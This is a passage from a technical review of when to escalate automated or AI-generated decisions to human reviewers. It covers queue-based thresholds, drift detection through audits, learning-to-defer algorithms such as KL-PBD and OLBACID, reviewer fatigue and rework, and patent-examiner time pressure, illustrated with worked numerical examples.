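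They also prove that the rule's average loss exceeds that of an idealised benchmark by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the longest post lifetime. For a system that automates everything, or one that sends everything to people, the excess grows in proportion to the lifetime. No deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth than the square root. The guarantee holds when arrivals and staffing change over time, but it only limits how fast the excess grows and can't be used to predict the loss on a particular platform.

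How closely the threshold has to follow drift depends on how fast the drift is. Kumar and colleagues tested three simple policies in their model of a server with adjustable speed, as the arrival rate moved up and down among eight levels. The best constant speed cost 28% to 76% more than the optimal policy. A second policy responded to the queue but assumed that the arrival rate always equalled its long-run average. It cost only 1% to 9% more than the optimum, and did worst when the rate changed slowly. A third policy responded to the queue and assumed that the current arrival rate was permanent. It was nearly optimal in some of the slow cases, but cost up to 14% more than the optimum when the rate changed quickly.

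The pattern in these savings probably carries over to escalation thresholds, but their sizes do not, because speeding up a server is a different and more powerful remedy than moving a threshold. If drift lasts five minutes, an operator loses little by ignoring it and watching only the queue. If it lasts a week, the operator can calculate separate thresholds for normal running and for drift, as if each state were permanent, and switch between them.

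An operator can also respond to a backlog by shortening reviews instead of doing fewer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers check AI-generated drafts, and each extra minute of checking removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk of error. Drafts below a risk cut-off get no review, and riskier drafts above it get more time. When time becomes scarcer, the cut-off rises and every draft above it gets less time. This spreads the shortage over all the cases, whereas raising the threshold alone puts all of it on the borderline ones.

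## Estimating the current error rate from reviewed cases

To set its threshold, an organisation needs to know how much harm automated errors currently cause at each risk score. It can estimate this only from cases whose correct answers it knows, and most of those answers come from its own reviewers. The estimate therefore uses some of the review capacity it is meant to help allocate. It also comes late, because cases wait in the queue before reviewers decide them. Finally, it suffers from selective labels, because reviewers mostly see cases above the threshold, while the tolerance limits errors below it.

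### How long it takes to notice drift

If every error in the worked example costs 100, a case with score s has an error probability of s²/2 in the normal state and s² in drift. Among cases above the normal threshold of 0.234, the classifier is wrong about 8.5% of the time in the normal state and 17% in drift. The evidence favours drift by 20 to 1 after about 80 verdicts on average. The five reviewers need about 14 minutes to deliver these, and by Little's law the average verdict comes 18 minutes after the case arrives. The operator would therefore notice the drift after roughly half an hour, long after a five-minute drift has ended. This delay is a problem because the example is feasible only if the threshold changes with the state.

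The organisation has more time to detect a longer drift, but reviewers' verdicts reveal it only if it also affects cases above the threshold. For example, fraudsters might find a kind of payment that the classifier scores at 0.1. Reviewers would never see these payments, and their verdicts on riskier cases would not change. To find such errors, the organisation has to audit a random sample of the cases it automates.

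Audits of low-risk cases are slow to reveal a change in the error rate because errors among them are rare. At the normal threshold, the classifier is wrong on about 1.2% of automated cases. If that rate doubled, reaching the same 20-to-1 evidence would take about 650 audits. The team has 0.287 reviews a minute to spare at this threshold. If it used all of them for audits, it would need about 38 hours and have no time to clear any backlog.

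### What past audits can establish

Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee anything about today's error rate unless the organisation assumes something about how fast that rate can change. Suppose a bank is about to approve a group of payments without knowing which are fraudulent. Its records could be the same whether every payment is legitimate or every payment is fraudulent, so it would make the same decision in either case. If every payment is fraudulent, any guarantee that the error rate is below 100% is false. More past data does not help, because that data could also be the same in both cases.

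Deng therefore assumes a maximum rate of change, L. Today's error rate among automated cases is at most the average rate among the audited ones plus L times the mean age of the audits. The bank automates cases in a range of scores only if

U + L × (mean age of the audits) ≤ α

Here α is the limit on errors per automated case, and U is an upper confidence bound on the audited error rate. If k of n audits found an error, and q = k/n, then U is the largest p for which

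n [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] ≤ ln(1/δ)

where δ is the accepted probability of automating a range that exceeds the limit. The proof requires random audits with the same probability for every case in the range. The bank also has to choose the period that the audits cover before it sees their results.

With a limit of 2% and δ = 5%, the bank needs at least 149 audits with no errors. Deng divides the 5% among all the days of the test, 40 possible thresholds and two automated actions (approving and blocking), which raises the minimum to 390 on the first day. If the allowance for age takes up half the 2% limit, the minimum rises to 784.

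One day's record from the IEEE-CIS data illustrates the calculation. Simulated audits had checked 6,643 payments with scores of at most 0.0373 and found 85 errors, a rate of 1.28%. The bound U was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, and the audits were 15.2 days old on average. The system could approve these payments with L set to zero, and could still have done so with L as high as 0.006 percentage points a day. At that pace, an error rate of 1.28% would take about seven months to double.

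An allowance that grows with age suits gradual drift, but to cover a sudden doubling like the one in the worked example, it would have to be at least as large as the error rate. In this record, that would bring the total to about 3.2%, well over the limit.

The bank also has to choose L largely by judgement. Deng tried to estimate it from each dataset's history, but the audits were too sparse to rule out very large changes. On IEEE-CIS, the upper bound on the day-to-day change was typically about eight times the error limit.

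An allowance that is too small can lead the system to automate when the error rate is above the limit. Deng simulated cases where the true error rate was 5% above the limit, so the system should not have automated. It did so in at most 4% of trials with the correct allowance, up to 61% with half that allowance, and almost 100% with none. An allowance 50% too large nearly eliminated these mistakes, but the system then authorised automation in only 1.2% of the trials where it was safe, compared with 29.5% under the correct allowance.

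### Decisions and audits from the same analysts

In Deng's framework, the same analysts decide the unclear cases and audit the automated ones, and a single ledger counts both. More audits provide more evidence for automation but take up more of the analysts' time. Deng tested four audit rates on IEEE-CIS, with each correct answer arriving after three days. The last column of the table shows the reported totals, and the other columns follow from them because every automated case has the same chance of an audit.

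| Audit rate | Automated | Left to analysts | Audits of automated cases | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.8% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 85.3% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% removes 8.5% of all payments from analysts' workload and adds 4.7% in extra audits. Raising it to 20% removes another 2.8% and adds 9.1%. Deng's main experiment, which fixed the period of evidence in advance, gave a total of 24.1% at the 10% rate. The best rate depends on the data and on how long answers take to arrive. On two other datasets, of card payments and Bitcoin transactions, 20% gave the lowest workload when answers arrived immediately.

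The assumed speed of drift has a much larger effect than the audit rate. The next table gives L as a percentage of the error limit, so 1% means the error rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day. The totals again follow from the share of payments automated, with 10% of those payments audited.

| Assumed drift per day | Automated | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 24% |
| 0.5% of the limit | 71.1% | 36% |
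| 1% of the limit | 53.0% | 52% |
| 2.5% of the limit | 5.4% | 95% |
| 5% of the limit | 0% | 100% |

A bank that can review 30% of its payments does not have enough capacity for even the slowest drift in this table. The guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed value of L, which a bank may be tempted to choose to fit its available staff.

Even when the mean workload is below capacity, some days exceed it. With no assumed drift, the mean was 24.1%, but the workload exceeded 30% on 8.8% of the simulated days and reached 38% on the busiest 1%. On a day with 3,267 payments, a 38% workload exceeds a 30% capacity by about 260 reviews. An average day has room for about 190 extra reviews, so the backlog would last into a second day. The workload varied much more in the card data, where the mean was 46% but the workload exceeded 50% in about 41% of the simulated hours. In at least one hour in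 twenty, the analysts had to review everything.

Deng's framework counts reviews but does not model a queue, and it fixes the delay before answers arrive. In a real system, a heavier workload would lengthen the wait and make the evidence older. Older evidence requires a larger allowance, so the system would automate less and send more cases to the queue. The backlog could therefore grow even if arrivals and the true error rate stayed the same.

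The tests suggest this effect could be strong. On the card data, with 10% of payments audited, the system had enough evidence to automate some payments in 25.4% of hours when answers arrived immediately. This fell to 12.1% with a three-hour delay and to 2.9% with a seven-hour delay. Reviewing audits before other cases would weaken the feedback, because the evidence would stay fresh even as the backlog grew.

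### A small queue for learning

Lykouris and Weng give some reviews this kind of priority in their model of content moderation. Their basic policy, BACID, is the simple rule that uses queue length in place of the shadow price. It assumes that the platform already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be, and admits a post of type k when

β r_k ℓ_k ≥ Q_k

where r_k is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post, ℓ_k is the number of periods for which people view it, and Q_k is the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

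A higher weight β admits more posts, which reduces the loss from unreviewed posts but increases the loss from a longer queue. Lykouris and Weng set β = 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of post types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime of a post. With two types and a longest lifetime of 10,000 periods, β is about 1/141. If r_k is 0.5, the policy stops admitting posts of type k once about 36 are waiting.

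BACID's average regret, the loss per period above that of an idealised benchmark with immediate reviews, is at most of order

w√(Kℓ_max) + K

where w is the length of the windows within which the benchmark has to keep admissions within review capacity.

A platform that doesn't know r_k has to estimate it from past verdicts. The usual approach in such learning problems is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable value consistent with the data. Here, the platform overestimates the benefit of a review so that types with few verdicts are more likely to join the queue.

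Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone can fail completely, using the example of a platform with text posts and videos. Text posts are as likely to be harmful as harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful but have a much shorter lifetime. The text posts arrive first and form a long queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the policy picks a post from the longest queue, adjusted for review speed, which is always the text queue. Videos are admitted but never reach a reviewer. Without verdicts on videos, the platform keeps its estimate of their average harm at zero and leaves them all up. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos.

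The optimistic rule counts only a review's benefit to the video being reviewed. It leaves out how the verdict also helps the platform classify later videos correctly.

OLBACID, the learning version of the policy, adds a second queue that holds at most one post and has priority over the main one. A post can enter it if the platform is still unsure whether posts of its type are harmful on average, meaning that the confidence interval for their average harm extends beyond a small margin on both sides of zero. In the simulation, videos no longer qualify for this queue after about 100 verdicts. Learning adds a term to the average regret that is roughly proportional to Kℓ_max/√T, where T is the number of periods, along with others that shrink faster. This added regret therefore fades over time, as long as there is nothing new to learn.

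### Assuming the worst about the model

KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose for a language model backed by an expert, groups questions into K confidence levels. In the tests, confidence was the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed. The algorithm estimates the model's accuracy at each level only from questions that the expert has finished.

For each level, KL-PBD calculates the lowest accuracy that is consistent with the verdicts so far. If N verdicts show an average accuracy of ĥ, this is the smallest value q for which

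N [ĥ ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

where T is now the number of rounds, with at most one question in each. The algorithm then acts as if these lowest values were the true accuracies. It calculates the best policy for them, including the cost of congestion, and passes a question to the expert if the lowest value for its level is below the threshold for the current backlog. The threshold falls as the backlog grows, so the algorithm collects fewer verdicts when the expert is busy.

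If the system underestimates the model's accuracy, it sends more questions to the expert, and the extra verdicts correct the estimate. If it overestimates the accuracy, it accepts the model's answers, gets no verdicts and may never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues tested a version that used the plain average of past verdicts instead of the lowest plausible value. Over 100 runs with a small model on competition mathematics, it sent between 15% and 31% of questions to the expert. Its loss exceeded that of the best possible policy by between 11 and 10,658, where one wrong answer counts as 1. The runs with the fewest referrals tended to have the highest losses.

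KL-PBD's total regret is at most of order K ln T/γ, where γ is the smallest non-zero gap between any level's accuracy and a threshold that the best policy uses. If some gaps are tiny, the bound is of order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in general. These bounds are totals over all rounds, so the average regret per question falls towards zero. The benchmark policy uses the true accuracies but is subject to the same queue, so it is more realistic than a benchmark with immediate reviews.

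The main tests used 100,000 questions and an expert who had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. Consulting the expert added a penalty of 0.25, and each waiting question added 0.03 a round. The table shows the extra penalty over the best possible policy for Qwen3-4B, the largest of three small models.

| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
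| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average of past verdicts | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement taken as accuracy, no learning | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Learning helped most on the medical questions, where agreement among the model's answers was a poor guide to correctness. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the model was right only 79% of the time. On competition mathematics, agreement predicted correctness well enough that the method with no learning beat KL-PBD and was still ahead after 200,000 questions. KL-PBD+ had the lowest cost on all three sets of questions.

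KL-PBD is conservative, so it needs many reviews. The accuracy threshold in these tests is never above 0.69. Even if the model made no mistakes at some level, KL-PBD would need 39 verdicts before it accepted that level's answers at every backlog. All 21 levels would need about 800 verdicts, which would take the five reviewers in the worked example more than two hours.

### When the machine's failures are visible

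*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a helpdesk where the operator sees at once whether a chatbot has resolved a task. Using the chatbot costs money, and unresolved tasks wait for a human agent in separate queues, one for each type of task. At first, the operator does not know the chatbot's success rates or how quickly the agent completes each type.

Their policy, UCB-DPP, uses the chatbot on a task of type k when

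r_k p_k Q_k ≥ V

where r_k is the penalty for leaving such a task unfinished, p_k is an optimistic estimate of the chatbot's success rate, Q_k is the number of tasks of that type waiting for the agent, and V is a constant. The agent works on the type with the largest product of penalty, queue length and estimated speed. With V = √T, where T is the number of tasks, the policy's total regret is at most of order K√(T ln T).

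Optimism works here because an optimistic estimate leads the operator to use the chatbot, which produces the data that correct the estimate. In KL-PBD, the data come from the expert, so the algorithm has to be pessimistic about the machine. Both policies favour the action that produces information. The optimistic version of BACID also favours review, but it doesn't ensure that the posts it admits reach a reviewer.

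Montanari and colleagues also prove that the queues are mean-rate stable, a weak form of stability that requires only that the expected backlog divided by T tend to zero. The bound on UCB-DPP's backlog can still grow roughly with √T. In the simulation of 30,000 tasks, V is 173. Once the policy has a good estimate of the success rate, it does not use the chatbot for the most common type of task until about 92 tasks are waiting. With a horizon of three million tasks, it would wait for about 920. The proof assumes that every type of task has some spare capacity, so it does not cover a system at the limit of its capacity.

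The model assumes that every error is detected. In fraud screening or moderation, the dangerous errors are automated decisions that look successful, and a policy that learned from apparent successes would count them as evidence for automation.

### Fixed and changing error rates

Of these four guarantees, only Deng's allows error rates to change.

| Method | What it guarantees | Error or success rates | Arrivals and human capacity |
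|---|---|---|---|
| Deng's framework | Automated error rates within their limits, with a chosen probability | May rise up to an assumed speed | No queue in the model |
| OLBACID | Average loss close to a benchmark | Unknown but fixed | May change over time |
| KL-PBD | Total cost close to the best policy | Unknown but fixed | Random, with fixed averages |
| UCB-DPP | Total cost close to the best policy, and mean-rate stable queues | Unknown but fixed | Random, with fixed averages |

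Like Wang and Rachev's adaptive threshold, the three learning policies weigh penalties against each other without setting an error tolerance. KL-PBD must accept the model's answer whenever the expert's queue is full, however unreliable it is.

KL-PBD is especially vulnerable to drift. Once the lowest plausible accuracy for a level is above every threshold, the algorithm stops sending questions at that level to the expert. This is correct if the accuracy never changes, but if the model later gets worse at that level, the expert won't see the new errors and the accuracy estimate will stay high indefinitely. KL-PBD+ starts sending questions at that level to the expert again after enough have gone unreviewed, because its margin of caution widens as they accumulate. But the margin grows only logarithmically, so these reviews become rare.

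OLBACID usually keeps receiving some verdicts on each type of post, but it gives old verdicts the same weight as new ones. Suppose it has 1,000 verdicts on a type that was 5% harmful, and the type suddenly becomes 95% harmful. If a harmful post does as much damage as a harmless one does good, the policy needs another 1,000 verdicts before it starts to remove these posts. Lykouris and Weng list harm that changes over time as a problem for future work.

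One way to keep the estimate current is to discard old verdicts, but fewer verdicts mean wider confidence intervals, and a cautious policy then sends more cases to review. Another is to keep auditing a random share of automated cases for as long as the system runs. Both use review capacity even when the error rate has not changed.

In the worked example, keeping the threshold at its lower drift value all the time takes only 0.89 more reviews a minute than changing it with the state, about three quarters of one reviewer's output. Audits to track the current error rate are worthwhile only if they use fewer reviews than this. Audits that used half as many would take about a day to detect a doubling of errors that affected only automated cases, and the system would exceed its error tolerance until then. That may be acceptable if drifts last for weeks. If they last only minutes, the audits would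 not detect them in time, and it would be better to keep the lower threshold permanently.

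## Reviewers who tire, hurry or miss errors

So far, every reviewed case has ended in the right decision and added nothing to the error cost. Real reviewers make mistakes, and may make more when they are tired or short of time. An organisation that wants to limit total harm has to count both kinds of error against its tolerance:

E[1(S < T) · c(S, θ)] + P(S ≥ T) · g ≤ ε

The new second term is the share of cases that people review, multiplied by g, the average cost of reviewers' errors per reviewed case. If every error costs 100 and reviewers get 0.2% of cases wrong, then g = 0.2.

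### How accurate reviewers have to be

At ε = 0.5, the five reviewers in the worked example are so close to the capacity boundary that one mistake in about 3,000 reviews uses enough of the tolerance to put them past it.

Hiring more reviewers reduces total error only down to a limit. Total error is lowest when each case goes to either the classifier or the reviewer, whichever is expected to do less harm, which gives a total of E[min(c(S, θ), g)]. This stays within 0.5 only if g is at most 0.53 in the normal state and 0.52 in drift, so reviewers have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If they are right only 99% of the time, hiring more of them can't bring total error within 0.5, although nine perfect reviewers would be enough to meet any tolerance.

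Accuracy on the same cases without review also matters. The classifier is wrong on about 8.5% of cases above the normal threshold, so reviewers with the same error rate would leave as many errors as they found.

### When mistakes increase with load

Wang and Rachev leave fatigue to future research, but they note that it would create a new trade-off because escalating too much would make reviewers less accurate. A variation on the worked example shows how this could make every threshold fail.

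Suppose there are nine reviewers, who can finish 10.8 cases a minute, so the queue is stable even if the organisation escalates everything. Their error rate is 0.2% when they have little to do and rises with the square of utilisation to 1% at full load, so g = 0.2 + 0.8ρ². These rates are assumptions, chosen to make the effect visible. In the normal state, the costs per arriving case are:

| Threshold | Share reviewed | Utilisation | Reviewers' error rate | Cost of automated errors | Cost of reviewers' errors | Total |
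|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 42% | 39% | 0.32% | 1.04 | 0.13 | 1.17 |
| 0.20 | 66% | 61% | 0.49% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.15 | 78% | 72% | 0.61% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 89% | 82% | 0.74% | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 0.89% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The total falls as the organisation escalates more, reaches a minimum of about 0.59 near T = 0.165, and then rises. The tolerance is 0.5, so no threshold meets it, even though the queue is stable at every threshold.

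The minimum comes at a fairly high threshold because each extra review makes the reviewers busier and therefore less accurate on other cases. The total expected loss from an extra review is g plus ρ times the rate at which g rises with ρ. At the minimum, the first term, the expected loss from errors on the extra case itself, is 0.58, and the second, from added mistakes on other cases, is 0.76. An organisation that measured only the reviewers' current accuracy would miss the second, larger term and escalate too many cases.

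If the error rate stayed at 0.2% regardless of load, the tolerance would require an average of 6.4 reviews a minute, and six reviewers could keep up in the long run. With the load effect, the organisation needs 11 reviewers to meet the tolerance in the normal state and 12 in drift. Even with 12, the threshold in drift has to be between about 0.10 and 0.11. Lowering it to 0.08 as a precaution would push total error above the tolerance.

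### Errors that come back as work

A missed error can also cost time, if the same team has to put it right. Bartolucci and Vivo build this into their model of reviewers who check AI-generated drafts. The human time that a task takes is

T_A = r + MR

where r is the time spent checking, M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if not, and R is the time the rework takes. The probability that an error escapes is

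p(r) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞)e^(−κr)

The share of errors missed starts at p_0 with no review and falls towards p_∞, the share that no amount of checking would catch. The constant κ measures the reviewer's skill.

If rework takes μ_R on average and a person without AI needs τ_H for the whole task, the AI saves human time only if

r + p(r)μ_R < τ_H

This condition does not depend on how fast the software produces a draft. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a manual task takes an hour. Checking a draft takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts return for rework, which takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The AI route therefore takes about 51 minutes on average, 15% less than the manual task.

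Now suppose tasks arrive at a rate λ and the team supplies C hours of attention an hour. If manual work alone would overload the team, the share of tasks that go through the AI has to exceed

x_c = (λτ_H − C) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

where τ_A is the average time on the AI route. With C = 1 and 1.1 tasks an hour, x_c is 0.1/0.165, or 61%. An overload of 10% therefore requires the team to change how it handles most of its tasks, because each switch saves so little. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, even full adoption would leave the team overloaded.

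A stable queue can still be slow when task lengths vary a lot. In this model's terms, the mean wait for a team that works as a single reviewer is

W = λE[T²] / (2C(C − λE[T]))

A task that takes ten times as long as another adds a hundred times as much to E[T²]. In the illustration, the 15% of drafts that need rework account for 87% of E[T²]. When tasks arrive at 0.5 an hour, the AI shortens the average task by 15% but lengthens the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. Above 0.76 tasks an hour, the AI route has the shorter wait, because the manual team is so close to full load that saving time matters more than variability. At 1.1 tasks an hour with full adoption, the wait is nearly 14 hours, but it would be under seven if AI-assisted task times were as regular as manual ones.

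Hurrying can make this worse. Cutting a minute from each check creates more than a minute of rework if κ(p(r) − p_∞)μ_R is greater than 1. In the illustration, if all errors are catchable, this happens whenever another 15 minutes of checking would catch more than about half of the remaining errors. Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, analyse the same problem in services where customers may have to return. Faster service relieves congestion in the short run but can add to it later by creating more rework.

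The five reviewers in the worked example have only about half a second to spare on each review, so very little rework is enough to overload them. If each mistake later took ten minutes to correct, one mistake in about 1,100 reviews would be too many.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that this accounting works only if someone follows cases after the handover. If customers, auditors or another department deal with the missed errors, the review team looks more productive than it is.

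### Why busy reviewers check less

A reviewer who checks less carefully during a rush may be making a sensible choice. Bartolucci and Vivo suppose that the reviewer sees some signs of trouble in a draft and judges that it contains an error with probability π. An escaped error costs K, and an hour of the reviewer's time costs w, mostly because other tasks have to wait. If all errors are catchable, the reviewer chooses r to minimise

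Kπe^(−κr) + wr

At the minimum, another moment of checking costs as much as it saves, so κKπe^(−κr) = w. This gives

r = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/w)

or no review at all if π is below the cut-off π* = w/(κK). Substituting r back into πe^(−κr) shows that every draft the reviewer checks leaves with the same remaining probability of error, π*. The cut-off is therefore also the error rate after review.

The cost w depends on how busy the team is, which in turn depends on how much time reviewers spend checking. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of w that is consistent with the delay it produces. They then make risky drafts more common, with the same number of drafts arriving:

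| | Ordinary mix | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewer time, w | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Cut-off for review, π* | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Human time per draft | 0.67 hours | 0.83 hours |
| Utilisation | 50% | 62% |
| Mean wait | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |

After the change, reviewers are busier than before but spend less time on each risky draft. A draft with a 30% probability of error gets no review. One with a 50% probability gets about 13 minutes of review instead of 46, and its probability of error after review is 33% instead of 11%.

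These figures come from an illustrative calculation, not from observing reviewers. Their size depends on the assumed values of K, κ and the cost of waiting, but the direction of the effect follows from the formula. The rule conflicts with a fixed error tolerance because it lets the error rate rise whenever time becomes more valuable. An organisation with such a tolerance has to set a minimum standard of checking and accept the extra delay.

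In fraud screening and moderation, attackers can also learn a predictable cut-off and keep their cases just below it, where there is little scrutiny. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest checking some low-risk drafts at random, but a congested team does not have the reviewer time for this.

### Evidence on tired reviewers

Evidence from radiology suggests that human accuracy can change a great deal within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites another mammography study, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Neither result concerns queue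 length, so both are better evidence for an effect of time spent working than for an effect of congestion.

Some people also get worse at much easier tasks. Mou and colleagues examined CIFAR-10H, a record of people sorting small photographs into ten categories such as cats and trucks. They found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. These cases do not show how common such declines are.

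Both groups of researchers then built systems that send fewer cases to a reviewer whose accuracy has fallen, and tested these systems mainly on simulated reviewers.

Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, learns by trial and error which images to pass to a reviewer, within limits on the total number. It counts the cases the reviewer has handled in a session. The simulated reviewers' accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In the test on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, their accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks at 80–100% and can fall to 40–50% within a session of 200 images.

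The researchers compared methods by their average accuracy over every possible split of work between software and reviewer. On CIFAR-100, FALCON scored 74.0% and the best of four other methods scored 71.0%. On three other image collections, FALCON led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Its lead on CIFAR-100 was larger when reviewers tired faster. When every method could train on the particular fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points with reviewers who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

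Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call a real-world human study, but no new people took part. They simulated a reviewer of colon tissue images whose performance followed the decline found in the mammography study. FALCON again did best. The simulation treats every image as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session, so it provides little evidence about the value of breaks or of mixing easy and hard cases.

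Mou and colleagues' system does not assume a particular fatigue curve. It learns how accuracy usually changes over a session and also uses the reviewer's recent results, when these are available. For their main test, they simulated reviewers with the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H annotators. They then replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had actually given, which brings the test closer to real behaviour:

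| Annotator | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers | 95% interval for real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| 1004 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| 54 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points | Too few answers to tell |

The gains are measured against a system that ignores time. Most of them came from using the usual pattern of reviewer accuracy, since withholding recent results reduced them by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when a reviewer suddenly became less accurate than the pattern predicted.

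The replay used answers that already existed, so the system's choices could not change how tired the annotators were. The researchers also tested the system on the same annotators whose curves it had learned. The replay is therefore decent evidence that a system can exploit a known decline, but weaker evidence that the system would work with a new reviewer whose workload it controls.

Both systems automate more cases when a reviewer tires, but neither has a queue or an error tolerance. An organisation already at its highest permitted threshold cannot automate more, so it has to find a fresh reviewer or let the cases wait.

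A system that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer also stops collecting data on that reviewer's accuracy. Mou and colleagues note that it may not detect when the reviewer has recovered, and they suggest sending an occasional case to check. This is the selective-labels problem again, with the reviewer's accuracy unknown instead of the classifier's.

### What a skewed mix of cases does to reviewers

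The threshold also affects reviewers' accuracy by determining which cases they see. A classifier tends to be less certain about the kinds of case that were rare in its training data, so it sends reviewers a disproportionate share of them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured this with three common methods of choosing which cases to send. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the system sent reviewers about 10% of all cases, it sent them between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

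The researchers also made one category rare in the training data for three other tasks. In a task on abusive tweets, that category rose from about half of the deferred cases to about 90% under all three methods. The rise was smaller in a task with ten categories of photograph, from about 6% to about 30%.

They then tested the effect on people, recruiting 300 participants online and keeping the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth" without feedback. All the pictures came from a set that a deferral method had passed to people. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth galaxies.

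Participants were worse at recognising whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They correctly classified 62% of smooth galaxies when 90% of the pictures were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were, though the difference between 72% and 79% was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even split and about 65% with either skewed one.

Earlier research on visual search suggests, by contrast, that airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare targets, apparently because they get used to finding nothing. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical ones. In the skewed groups, but not the even group, participants who switched answers were more likely to be wrong after a longer run. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative because they looked for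 the pattern only after seeing the main result.

Accuracy did not change over the 150 pictures, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. But the participants were not experts, and nobody told them what mix to expect. Professional reviewers who know that most of their queue is harmless may behave more like the airport screeners. Either way, a reviewer's accuracy on a balanced test isn't a safe estimate of their accuracy on a queue with a very different mix.

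In the worked example, g would then depend on the threshold even if the reviewers never got tired. The classifier is right on more than nine in ten of the cases they get, so if they can see its verdict, the right answer is usually to agree. An effect like the one in the galaxy experiment would lead them to overturn too many correct verdicts, and the rare-target effect would lead them to approve too many wrong ones.

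### Patent examiners with less time

The best field evidence here on time pressure comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where the time an examiner gets for each application depends partly on pay grade and falls as the examiner is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule to study how time affects decisions. They followed individual examiners over their careers, which avoids comparing strict examiners with lenient ones.

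Patent examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents after promotions that cut their time for each application. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners had not simply become better at recognising good applications.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that, in data covering 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, but this is an extrapolation, since no office has tried doubling the time. A promotion also brings more experience and less supervision, so time may not explain the whole difference between grades.

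The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a reason for refusal tends to err by granting it. Frakes and Wasserman put the average examination at 19 hours. If doubling that time changed 19 decisions in every 100, each changed decision would take about 100 extra hours of work. Careful review can therefore take many hours per error prevented, even when errors are common.

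A hurried examiner also has a reason to grant a patent, because a refused applicant can file again and create rework. The Hamilton Project (2023) describes a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman to limit such repeat applications, partly to reduce the backlog. A wrongly granted patent mostly becomes a problem for competitors and courts. Bartolucci and Vivo warn about this situation, where a team's own figures improve because other people deal with its mistakes.

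A moderation or fraud team has a similar default if reviewers see the classifier's verdict and agreeing is quicker than overturning it. Under time pressure, they could agree with the classifier more often, and review would then add little protection. The patent study does not test this, and examining a patent for 19 hours is very different from checking a post for 50 seconds.

### A queue with a good and a bad steady state

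Congestion can also make each review take longer. A reviewer may have to deal with complaints about late cases or look up information again because it has gone out of date. Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025), in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown*, point to healthcare, where patients who wait longer can need more treatment. Staff may also speed up at first under high load and slow down later. The model in *Modeling Load and Overwork Effects in Queueing Systems with Adaptive Service Rates* includes both effects, with a separate measure of how long the load has been high.

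When reviewers slow down, the queue grows, and a longer queue may slow them further. Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015) studied this effect in *Service systems with slowdowns*, using a queue where people who wait too long give up. If load affects speed only slightly, the system behaves like an ordinary queue but needs some adjustment to its staffing. If load affects speed strongly, the system switches at random between long periods of short waits and long periods of poor service, a behavior they call bistability.

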